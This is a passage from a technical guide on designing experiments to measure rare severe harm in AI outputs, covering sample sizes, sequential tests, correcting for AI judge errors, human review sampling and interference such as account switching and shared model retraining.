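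The developer can also state the margin as a ratio, such as an increase of less than 50%. This suits the conditional test, because a 50% increase means that 60% of cases come from the treated arm. If the true rates are equal, showing that the share is below 60% takes about 191 cases, or 477,000 users per arm. This is more data than the absolute margin of 10 requires, because the ratio margin depends on the control rate, which the test must also estimate.

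### What user data can save

Adjusting for pre-test data shortens a test for severe harm very little, even when the data include a strong predictor of that harm. The same adjustment often shortens experiments on ordinary product metrics. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a streaming company's test of a new app version, in which adjusting for the same devices' earlier playback delays clearly reduced the time to a result.

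Suppose a developer can identify, before the test, a high-risk 10% of users who account for three quarters of level 4 cases. Their rate is 150 per 100,000, compared with 5.6 for everyone else. This is an excellent predictor by most standards, with a 27-fold difference in risk. But stratifying by it removes only the variance between the groups:

0.1 × (0.0015 − 0.0002)² + 0.9 × (0.000056 − 0.0002)² ≈ 0.00000019

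The total variance is 0.0002, so stratification removes about 0.1% of it. That reduces the number of users needed by a few hundred out of 392,000. Almost all the variance remains because 99.85% of high-risk users have no level 4 output. The calculation assumes that each group makes up the same share of both arms and that the mitigation changes the groups' rates by similar proportions.

The same information is far more useful for deciding whose conversations to score. Scoring everything may be too expensive, especially if humans check the results. For a fixed number of scored users, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. High-risk users should then make up 37% of the scored sample instead of 10%, so each is about five times as likely to be scored as a user outside that group. The analyst corrects for this oversampling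 by giving each high-risk user a weight of 0.27 and every other user a weight of 1.42.

This cuts the number of users the developer must score to estimate the control rate by about 44%. For a standard error of 2 per 100,000, the number falls from 500,000 to 280,000. Several assumptions lie behind that figure:

- The developer knows the two groups' rates well enough in advance to choose the right mix.
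- Every user costs the same to score. In practice, high-risk users may have many more conversations.
- There are enough high-risk users to sample, and the developer isn't already scoring everyone. If it is, the only way to oversample is to enroll more high-risk users in the test.
- The figure applies to the control arm. It carries over to the treated arm only if the mitigation leaves the concentration of harm unchanged.

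If the mitigation's ten extra cases per 100,000 all came from ordinary users, oversampling would reduce the number of users to score in the treated arm by only 15%. If the risk flag were unrelated to severe harm, the developer would need to score 30% more users than with a simple random sample. Moderate oversampling is therefore safer than the theoretical optimum when the developer has little past data on severe cases.

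### Testing several thresholds

Testing all four thresholds with a uniform band raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.5. Detecting the rise at level 4 then requires about 557,000 users per arm, 42% more than when testing level 4 alone.

Fixing one primary threshold in advance makes this correction unnecessary, but the choice of threshold matters more than the correction. Moderate or high harm is ten times as common as high harm alone, so a test needs only about 39,000 users per arm to detect a 50% rise in its rate. But a test at this threshold would miss the problem in the running example, where the effect on moderate or high harm is zero. Pooling levels 3 and 4 makes sense only if the developer considers them about equally unacceptable.

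Some uniform bands are far too wide for rare harm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe a method that Netflix uses to compare whole distributions when it releases new software. For a single analysis at the end of a test, their band has a half-width r on the difference between two equal arms if each arm has

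n = 2 ln(4/α) / r²

users, where α is the allowed error rate. At 5% error and a half-width of 10 per 100,000, this comes to about 876 million users per arm. A pointwise interval of the same width at level 4 needs about 192,000.

The difference arises because the band has the same width at every threshold, so it must be wide enough for the middle of a distribution, where about half of users fall on each side and random error is greatest. The variance is 0.25 there but only 0.0002 at level 4. The bootstrap's uniform band avoids this because its width varies by threshold.

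### Monitoring the test as it runs

A developer won't want to wait for 392,000 users per arm if severe cases accumulate among the first 50,000. But repeatedly applying an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result produces many false alarms. In simulations by Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate gave a false alarm in 36% of experiments when applied each time the data were checked. Their own method, developed for quantiles, gave false alarms in 1.2% of experiments. It requires an outcome with a smooth distribution, such as loading times, so it does not suit a five-level severity score.

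Anytime-valid methods control the chance of a false alarm over the whole experiment, however often the analyst checks the results. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, report that Adobe built them into its commercial experimentation service and tested them on thousands of real experiments. Applying them to the severe outputs of an AI system is still a proposal.

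The Netflix work is the most similar in motivation, because it also addresses what averages miss. Lindon and colleagues note that a new version can leave the mean delay before a video starts unchanged while making very long delays more common, which their engineers consider a severe fault. Their sequential test stops and raises an alarm as soon as the confidence band for the difference between versions shows that the new one is worse at some point in the distribution. It stops without an alarm when the band rules out, at every point, a deterioration larger than a chosen tolerance, which works much like a non-inferiority margin. The test detected longer delays in one release after about 65 seconds and a fall in successful video starts in another after 11 seconds. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

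Those speeds depended on a large volume of data and on faults that affected many users. For level 4 harm, the sequential version of the band would need about 3.5 billion users per arm to reach a half-width of 10 per 100,000.

#### Counting severe cases

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, offer a test that suits rare harm much better. Like the conditional test, it looks only at which arm each new case comes from. With a treated and b control cases, n in total, and equal arms, the simplest version calculates

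odds = 2ⁿ a! b! / (n + 1)!

These are the odds in favor of a real difference, assuming every possible split of cases between the arms seemed equally likely before the test. The developer stops when the odds reach 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error rate. If the mitigation has no effect, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the first eight severe cases all come from the treated arm, the odds are 28 and the test stops. With 30 treated and 20 control cases, the odds are 0.47, so the data slightly favor no difference. If cases keep arriving in that 60:40 ratio, the odds reach 20 after about 280 cases. A single exact test at the end would need about 110.

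The developer can reduce the number of cases needed by assuming from the start that large differences are unlikely. If the test assumes that the treated share of cases is probably between 40% and 60%, it takes about 230 cases to detect the 60:40 pattern instead of 280. But if every case from the beginning is a treated one, the test would then stop after 16 cases instead of eight. A developer who expects modest changes should use this narrower assumption, while one who mainly fears a disastrous mitigation should keep the original. Either way, the plan should state the assumption, because changing it after seeing data would invalidate the error rate.

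The test also remains valid when the overall rate of harm changes over time, for example after a news story, as long as the change affects both arms equally. Researchers don't have to wait for users to finish a test period. However, a user with several severe outputs should count only once, at the first.

#### Bands for the whole severity scale

A developer who wants to monitor every threshold can use the confidence bands introduced in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023). These bands allow the distribution to change during the test and estimate the average distribution so far. Under the worst possible sequence of data, such bands can stay too wide to be useful at some points.

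*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a band that widens slightly at a threshold each time a new value falls in the gap between the observed values around it. A five-level score has only five distinct values, so this can happen at most five times. One version of the band also adapts to the variance, which makes it much narrower in the tail. A rough calculation from the paper's formula suggests that two to three million users per arm would give a half-width of 10 per 100,000 at level 4, which is about a thousandth of the test size that the Netflix band requires.

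Their framework also covers reweighted data, which matters if the developer oversamples high-risk users. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that simple sequential intervals for such data widen in proportion to the largest weight. Methods that adapt to the variance largely avoid this widening.

#### Stopping for harm and stopping for success

Stopping a test early makes most sense when severe harm is rising. Stopping early to declare success is riskier, partly because a mitigation may only delay harm. If users need a few more days to find a way around a new filter, the treated arm will look safer in the first week. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) notes that treatment can change whose outcomes have been observed by a given date, which invalidates most sequential methods. It suggests that when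 conditions change over time, investigators may need to continue the test until they have observed everyone for a period fixed in advance.

A sensible plan would divide the allowed error between early stopping and the final analysis. The developer could give 1% to the sequential count of level 4 cases and stop the test if the odds reached 100, which in the simplest version would happen after 11 consecutive treated cases. The remaining 4% would go to a single analysis of level 4 harm at the end. To keep 80% power, that analysis would need about 419,000 users per arm instead of 392,000, a small increase for being able to stop a harmful mitigation early.

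## What does an imperfect AI judge do to the estimate?

The sample sizes above assume the judge always gives the right score. Suppose it wrongly gives level 4 to one in a thousand users who had no level 4 output. That would add 100 false cases per 100,000 users, five times the 20 real ones in the control arm. Errors this small can hide a rise in severe harm and, if they differ between the arms, make it look like a fall.

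### How an AI judge scores a user

An AI judge is a language model that grades a conversation against a written rubric, often with a short explanation. Yuan and colleagues prompted a reasoning model to do this and also used human reviewers. Researchers often reduce the grade to a yes-or-no answer. For example, Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted an output as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher.

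In the running example, each user's score is the score of their worst output, so every output is another chance for the judge to misclassify the user. Suppose users receive 100 outputs each, and the judge wrongly gives level 4 to one output in 100,000. If the errors are independent, about 0.1% of users without a severe output will be scored at level 4. A mitigation that leads people to rephrase and send 20% more messages would raise that to 0.12%, adding 20 false cases per 100,000 users, which is twice the real increase in the example.

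The developer therefore needs the judge's error rates per user, not per output. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI agents that handle transactions, had a similar mismatch. It measured the detection rate for patterns of defects, but the correction required a rate for single turns of a conversation, so the corrected figures were only rough.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Sensitivity, r, is the share of users with a true level 4 output whom the judge places at level 4. Specificity is the share of all other users whom it places lower, and the false positive rate, f, is 1 minus the specificity. If θ is the true share of users at level 4, the judge finds rθ of them and adds f(1 − θ) false cases. The observed rate is

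p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first two columns below show the running example when the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In the last column, the mitigation also changes the style of the answers, and the judge's specificity rises to 99.95% in the treated arm only.

| Per 100,000 users | Control | Treated, same specificity | Treated, higher specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level 4 cases | 20 | 30 | 30 |
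| True cases the judge finds | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Observed rate | 118 | 127 | 77 |

When the judge is equally accurate in both arms, a 50% rise looks like an 8% rise. The absolute difference shrinks only from 10 to 9, but the false positives add random error, so detecting the rise would take about 2.4 million users per arm instead of 392,000.

With the higher specificity in the treated arm, the same rise looks like a 35% fall. A far smaller change in specificity, to 99.909% in the treated arm, would hide the rise by making the two observed rates equal.

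*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of images and videos every day. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because a judge that misses 10% of them lowers the estimated prevalence by only 10%. The Pinterest team therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

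Style alone can change a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers in other styles. Human labels stayed almost exactly the same, but the verdicts of several open safety judges shifted. When the answers read like stories, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. Another judge, WildGuard, missed 12% instead of 2%, and its false positive rate halved from 12% to 6%. That drop was only from six errors to three among 50 safe answers, and newer judges may be less sensitive to style. But the halving is the same proportional change as in the table, and many mitigations change style, for example by adding warnings or replacing refusals with partial answers.

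### Confusion between neighboring levels

The arms can have different specificities even if the judge treats them identically. A judge is more likely to mistake a level 3 output for level 4 than to mistake a harmless one, so its false positive rate depends on how many near misses there are. In the running example, the mitigation halves the number of users at levels 1 and 2. Suppose the judge's chance of giving level 4 depends only on the true level:

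| True level | Chance of a score of 4 | Control users | Scored 4 | Treated users | Scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 98,000 | 9.8 | 98,900 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,200 | 12 | 600 | 6 |
| 2 | 5% | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| 3 | 10% | 180 | 18 | 170 | 17 |
| 4 | 90% | 20 | 18 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 87.8 | 100,000 | 74.9 |

Level 4 harm appears to fall by 15% in the judge's ratings, although it actually rose by 50%. The mitigation removed mild cases that the judge would have wrongly rated as level 4, and this reduction outweighs the increase in real level 4 cases.

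Errors of this kind are common. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician regraded 20 medical facts that AI models had sorted into three levels of importance. The clinician agreed with the models on 14 facts and differed by one level on the other six. The clinician moved down four of the seven facts that the models had placed at the top level.

### How accurate are AI judges?

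On common kinds of harm, some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, a judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of labels, and pairs of humans matched on 88.9%. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested severity scores for 100 counseling dialogues. The judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that humans considered harmful, but a judge can achieve a high rate by calling almost everything harmful. Agreement beyond chance was only fair (a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect).

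Judges can also rank outputs well but use the scale differently from experts. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 potentially harmful responses. The AI judge ranked the responses similarly but scored them 18.4 points higher, and the gap narrowed as the content became more harmful. A gap that varies with severity can bias the estimated effect of a mitigation, because the mitigation is supposed to change severity.

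Even with a carefully worded rubric, a judge may not apply the developer's definition of level 4. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of safety and found that they mostly kept using their own.

None of these results establishes a specificity of 99.9%. By the rule of three, a judge with no false positives among 100 harmless examples could still have a false positive rate of 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples with no errors. Overall agreement is even less informative, since a judge that never gave level 4 would be right for 99.98% of control users. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that, for one category of misuse, judges often agreed mainly because one label was so common.

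### Adjusting for known error rates

If the developer knows r and f, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

For the control arm, this is (118 − 100) / 0.899, or 20 per 100,000. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, estimating r and f from a calibration set that both humans and the judge have labeled.

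The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration set as in the test. The share of severe cases can differ between the two, so a developer could measure the judge's sensitivity on severe outputs from past incidents. This helps when severe cases are rare, but old incidents may be easier to recognize than new ones.

The judge's error rates need to be estimated separately for each arm. In the example with a change of style, pooling the calibration data from both arms would give an average false positive rate of 0.075%. Correcting with that average would give rates of 48 per 100,000 in the control arm and 2 per 100,000 in the treated arm. A 50% rise would then look like a 95% fall, which is a larger error than with no correction.

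*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real data in which correcting for a judge's errors made the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval for the difference entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

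Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model and checking whether it differs between them. This check is too weak for rare harm, so the developer has to compare the false positive rates directly. In the example, the value is 0.899 in the control arm and 0.8995 in the treated arm, so the judge appears equally accurate in both.

The confidence interval must also reflect the uncertainty in r and f. With n users in the arm, and m₁ severe and m₀ non-severe users in its calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

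[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Suppose humans check 10,000 non-severe and 100 severe users for the control arm, which has 392,000 users. The standard error is then 36 per 100,000, almost twice the rate itself. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about f, so scoring more users with the judge would not help.

A bootstrap can also do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to match comments from different peer reviewers, redrew the data and both error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected rate each time. It also set the corrected rate to zero when the observed rate was below the false positive rate. A developer should treat such a zero as a warning that the calibration has failed, not as evidence of safety. The formula also cannot correct for a judge that finds nothing. In one batch in *Catching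 One in Five*, the judge reported no defects, but humans confirmed 23.

Humans could instead label a random sample of the test's users and ignore the judge. With 10,000 labels, the standard error would be 14 per 100,000 instead of 36. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. In the running example, the adjustment would be worthwhile only if the judge's false positive rate fell below about 14 per 100,000.

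### Choosing which users humans check

Human labels are far more valuable if reviewers concentrate on users with high scores. The developer gives every user a known chance of review and counts each confirmed case as 1 divided by that chance. An invented result for the control arm might look like this:

| Judge's score | Users | Reviewed | Weight | Level 4 cases confirmed | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
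| 4 | 462 | 462 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0–2 | 389,538 | 5,000 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 78 cases, or 20 per 100,000. The calculated standard error is 2.4 per 100,000, barely more than the 2.3 for a perfect judge, because reviewers have removed every false positive. This approach requires fewer than 6,500 reviews per arm and no estimate of the judge's specificity.

The method assumes that the reviewers are right and that the developer knows each user's chance of being reviewed. The calculated precision also assumes that the judge almost never gives a severe case a score of 0 to 2, and the last row of the table is only weak evidence for that. Reviewers found no severe cases among 5,000 users with those scores, but the true rate in that group could still be as high as 60 per 100,000, which would mean 234 missed cases. Lowering that upper limit to 2 per 100,000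 would require 150,000 reviews.

Human mistakes in the last row can also greatly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly labeled 0.1% of those 5,000 users as severe, the five mistakes would count as 390 cases. Several experts should therefore confirm any severe case found among users with low scores. In Pinterest's data, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single review in both policy areas that Dobi and colleagues examined.

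Pinterest already samples in a similar way. It selects content using risk scores from its safety models, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. This made violations six to eleven times as common in the samples. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, following the risk score too closely made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

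### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average over all users in an arm and adds the average difference between human and judge in a labeled sample:

estimate = average judge score + average of (human label − judge score)

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the labeled users are a random sample of the arm rather than a collection of old incidents. The interval accounts for the judge's errors through the spread of the differences, so the developer doesn't have to estimate r and f.

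When harm is rare and the sample is a simple random one, the basic version is worse than using the human labels alone, because false positives make the differences between the judge's scores and the human labels vary about five times as much as the labels themselves. PPI++, a refined version, weights the judge's scores between 0 and 1 by how well they predict the human labels. In the running example the best weight is 0.15, and using the judge then reduces the variance by only 14%. The gain should be larger at level 1 and above, where true cases are more common.

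The formula also works when users have unequal chances of review, if the average difference uses the same weights as the table above. With those weights, it gives the same 78 cases at level 4. The choice of users to review therefore matters much more than the formula.

Mozer also warns against using one correction for both arms. A shared correction changes both rates by the same amount, so it leaves the bias in their difference, which separate corrections would remove. In the example with a change of style, a shared correction would leave the estimated effect at −41 per 100,000 instead of the true +10, no matter how many labels the developer collected.

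### Keeping the judge the same for both arms

The judge and the human reviewers should not know which arm an output comes from. The developer can remove system prompts, model names and dates, shuffle the outputs from both arms together, and use one rubric for all outputs. The experts in *FUSE* worked from sheets that left out the model's name and the judge's score.

This won't hide a recognizable style. If a mitigation adds the same helpline message to many answers, the judge can infer the arm. One possible check is to rewrite a sample from both arms in a common style, as Eiras and colleagues did, and see whether the scores change. Judges also tend to favor text they generated, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). If the mitigation is a new model from the judge's family, its outputs may get milder scores.

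A judge that resembles the mitigation is even more misleading. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of severe outputs, reducing them from 20 to 2 per 100,000, and the judge recognizes only the outputs that the classifier blocks. The judge will miss all the severe outputs that remain in the treated arm. Pinterest keeps its labeling model separate from the models that enforce its policies.

The judge's version and prompt should also stay fixed. Different models can make very different errors. In one policy area at Pinterest, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human review did, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. A provider may also update a model without notice, so human labels used to correct one version's errors may not work for the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,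 kept OpenAI's grading prompts fixed so that rates from before and after a release would be comparable. If the judge must change during a test, the developer should rescore the outputs of both arms with the new version.

### Harm that no transcript shows

Even a perfect judge would measure only the severity of outputs, not the harm that results from them. Someone may read detailed instructions for a weapon out of curiosity and never use them. Someone else may follow a slightly wrong dose from an answer that looks routine and be injured after the transcript ends. Omissions are also hard to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that judges of clinical notes overlook missing information, and a missing warning can be the most dangerous flaw in an answer.

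A mitigation can also change how often a severe output leads to harm. If treated users who receive a level 4 answer about self-harm also see a helpline number, fewer of them may go on to hurt themselves. In that case, a 50% rise in level 4 outputs would not mean a 50% rise in injuries. The mitigation could even reduce injuries while making severe outputs more common, or increase injuries while making them less common.

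User reports are a poor substitute for data on realized harm. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content, and people who seek out harmful content often don't report it. Follow-up surveys could ask about injuries or financial losses, but the people harmed most may be the least likely to answer. Until a developer has data on realized harm for both arms, it should describe its result as an effect on severe outputs, not on severe harm.

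## What if one user's assignment affects another's harm?

Even with a perfect judge, comparing the arms gives the wrong answer if the mitigation also changes harm among control users. This is called interference, and every estimate so far relies on there being none. Outcomes from the same person can be correlated even without interference. That doesn't bias the estimated effect, but it makes the estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent outcomes.

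### Many conversations from one user

Suppose a developer assigns users to the arms but scores each conversation separately. Each user has m conversations. The indicator for severe harm has variance σ² in each one, and any two conversations of the same user have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the user's average is then

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the conversations were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, call the extra factor the design effect, and it also applied to villages in the Mongolian loan experiment. With 50 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.05, it is 3.45, so 50 conversations contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between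 0 and 0.20.

When severe harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that any other particular conversation of a user's is severe, given that one of them is. A chance of 5% seems plausible for someone who seeks out severely harmful outputs.

The running example avoids this problem by giving each user a single score. Developers who score individual turns of a conversation have a worse version of it. Schessl (*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for links between measures of a conversation and signs of manipulation in 202 chatbot conversations. Schessl found 65 significant links when treating turns as independent, but 30 of them were no longer significant after a correction for dependence. The conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the data. In three public datasets, the same correction removed at most about 5% of the links, so the size of the problem varies widely.

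### Why not assign each message or conversation?

The design effect arises because the developer assigns users but counts individual conversations. Assigning each message or conversation separately would avoid most of the loss of precision but would create interference.

Suppose the software drew one of the two arms at random, with equal probability, for every message. A user who made the same request five times would have a 97% chance of reaching the control version at least once. Any severe output it produced would count against the control arm, even if a refusal in the treated arm had prompted the extra attempts. The bias can also go the other way, because the control version processes the whole conversation and an earlier refusal may make its next answer more cautious. A mitigation that responds to signs of risk building up over a conversation also couldn't work properly if it handled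 only half the messages.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that the two sides produce a conversation jointly, so each message depends on everything before it. In their example, a researcher randomly assigns some people to a rude chatbot. A therapist calms the conversation down, while an internet troll makes it much ruder. Random assignment identifies the effect of getting the rude chatbot, but not the effect of having a rude conversation, because how rude the conversation becomes depends partly on the person. In a safety test, the developer can therefore estimate the mitigation's effect by comparing treated users with control users, but can't estimate a refusal's effect by comparing conversations with and without one.

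*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a live test of software agents that assigned each new conversation to a version, so one person could use several versions. This is reasonable for comparing satisfaction ratings, but in a safety test, a user who got a refusal could keep opening new chats until one reached the control version. The smallest suitable unit of assignment is therefore the user.

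### When a few people run many accounts

Even the user can be too small a unit if the developer treats each account as a separate user. Someone determined to get a severe output may make hundreds of automated attempts from many accounts. At the running example's rate, only 20 of 100,000 control accounts have a level 4 output. A single group with 15 accounts could be responsible for most of those 20.

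A few actors can account for a large amount of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and trained their own models on those exchanges. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The severity scale doesn't measure this kind of unauthorized copying, but people seeking severe outputs could organize in the same way.

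If software assigned those accounts individually, each lab would almost certainly have some in both arms and could send its requests through whichever accounts worked better. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the campaigns, the lab running that campaign moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Assigning each lab as a unit would prevent switching between arms, but the test would then have only three independent units for this kind of misuse, with a one-in-four chance that all three landed in the same arm.

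### Severe harm that moves to the control arm

The most misleading kind of interference for a safety test is displacement, in which people blocked in the treated arm get the same output through a control account. Suppose a test has 100,000 accounts per arm and, without the mitigation, 200 in each arm would have a moderate or high score. The mitigation blocks 100 of the 200 people in the treated arm, and all 100 get what they wanted through a second account that happens to be in the control arm.

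After a full rollout, no control accounts are left. Suppose these people then take the harder route of rewording their requests until the mitigation fails.

| Situation | Severe cases, first 100,000 accounts | Severe cases, other 100,000 accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Test (first group treated) | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Full rollout | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The test shows a 67% reduction in severe harm, ten standard errors from zero, although the mitigation prevents none. Each person who switches widens the gap between the arms by two cases, because the treated arm loses one and the control arm gains one. A larger test would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

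The test would overstate the reduction in severe harm even if those people gave up after the full rollout. The reduction would then be 50%, compared with 67% in the test.

Displacement probably affects the tail more than the mean. Few people would switch accounts to get a mildly inappropriate joke, but someone seeking help with serious harm might. The estimated effect could therefore be accurate at levels 1 and 2, which dominate the mean, and wrong at levels 3 and 4.

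We do not know how often people switch accounts after a refusal. The published evidence is about bans, which give people a stronger reason to switch. Anthropic reports that new accounts replace banned ones, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so some harm may also move outside the developer's records.

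### Shared workarounds and shared reviewers

People also tell each other how to get around safeguards. Suppose one treated user in 100,000 finds a reliable workaround each month and posts it online. A test with 10,000 treated users would have about a 10% chance of producing such a post in a month, while a rollout to 10 million users would produce about 100. The test would overstate the lasting benefit because too few people would be looking for a workaround. If the workaround also defeats the existing safeguards, control users can copy it, which raises harm in the control arm and makes the mitigation look even better.

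Limited capacity for human review causes similar problems. Suppose a mitigation flags one user in 2,000 each day for review, and the reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day. With a million treated users, there are 500 flags a day and the reviewers can check them all. With 100 million, there are 50,000 flags a day and the reviewers can check only 2%. A mitigation that depends on prompt review would lose most of its effect at full scale.

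Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, studied mathematically how one participant's assignment can affect another's outcome in health programs. In one example, from Kenya, staff contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If the number of staff is fixed, the effect per patient shrinks once enrollment passes a certain point. Statistical power rises and then falls as the trial grows, so a larger trial can be less likely to detect the effect.

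When both arms share reviewers, the direction of the bias depends on how the mitigation changes the review queue. Extra flags from the treated arm delay reviews for control users, which raises harm in the control arm and makes the test overstate the benefit. A classifier that blocks outputs without human help may free reviewers to catch more cases in the control arm, which makes the test understate the benefit.

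A developer can reduce this bias by giving the treated arm its own reviewers, in proportion to its size. If 1% of users get the mitigation, they would get 1% of the reviewers. This imitates a full rollout imperfectly, because waits are longer with a small team than with a large one that has the same workload per person.

A developer could instead switch all users back and forth between the two versions. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023), a paper on services such as ride-hailing, notes that interference from congestion is easier to account for when all users have the same version at any given moment. With switching, though, users whom the mitigation blocked on Monday could try again on Tuesday, so this design handles problems with reviewers better than it handles displacement.

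### Models that learn from both arms

AI companies may retrain a model or a safety classifier while a test is running. If the retraining uses data from both arms, each arm's results depend partly on the other arm. Research on this problem concerns recommendation and advertising systems, not safety mitigations.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, show the direction of the bias. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to γ₀ − γ₁, where γ₀ and γ₁ measure how useful the control and treated versions' data are for learning. If the control version's data are more useful, the test makes the treated version look better than it is, because a full rollout would remove those data.

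A safety filter that learns from examples of severe outputs could work better during the test than after full deployment, because the control arm supplies examples that become scarcer once every user has the filter. The test would then overstate the filter's benefit. The bias reverses if the mitigation produces better training examples and the control arm's classifier also learns from them.

Brennan and colleagues also analyzed a live test in which a large recommendation system promoted newer content in some countries. Users in control countries engaged more with newer content too, especially where tastes overlapped with those in treated countries. This suggests that data from treated users changed the recommendations in control countries, though the researchers say this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

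Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes a remedy called weighted training. Each arm gets its own model, and both models learn from all the data, but each gives more weight to data typical of its own arm. A separate model predicts the probability e(x) that an item with features x came from the treated arm. If a share π of users is treated, the weights are

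- e(x)/π when training the treated arm's model;
- (1 − e(x))/(1 − π) when training the control arm's model.

For example, suppose half the users are treated and 60% of the data on long videos comes from them. All the long-video data then get a weight of 1.2 in the treated arm's model and 0.8 in the control arm's. Si proves that these weights vary the least among all weights that recover each arm's own mix of data.

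Si simulated tests of a video platform with 1.28 million users each. The treated version gave less weight to whether people finish a video, which favors long videos. These are the results for the share of short videos that the platform recommended:

| How the models learn | Bias | True standard deviation | Average standard error from the usual formula | False alarms when the arms are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
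| From both arms' data, pooled | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4% |
| Only from their own arm's data | −0.003 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 94% |
| Not at all during the test | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Weighted training | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 45% |

Weighted training had the smallest bias, but the usual standard error was far too small, so it gave a false alarm in 45% of tests with identical arms. Separate models gave false alarms even more often. Two models trained on different data differ by chance, and the usual formula leaves out this variation because it treats each user as independent.

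*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studies advertising auctions, where a model chooses an ad and bids for the chance to show it. The log records users' reactions only when the bid wins, so models that share a log learn from each other's choices of ads and prices. The paper tests filters that let the new model learn from the old model's entries only when both models would have made similar choices. In a simulation, the researchers compared each trained model's choices with those of a reference model trained without interference. The difference was 6.6 with shared logs, 0.8 with separate logs and 0.5 with the best filter, which kept 22% of the old model's entries.

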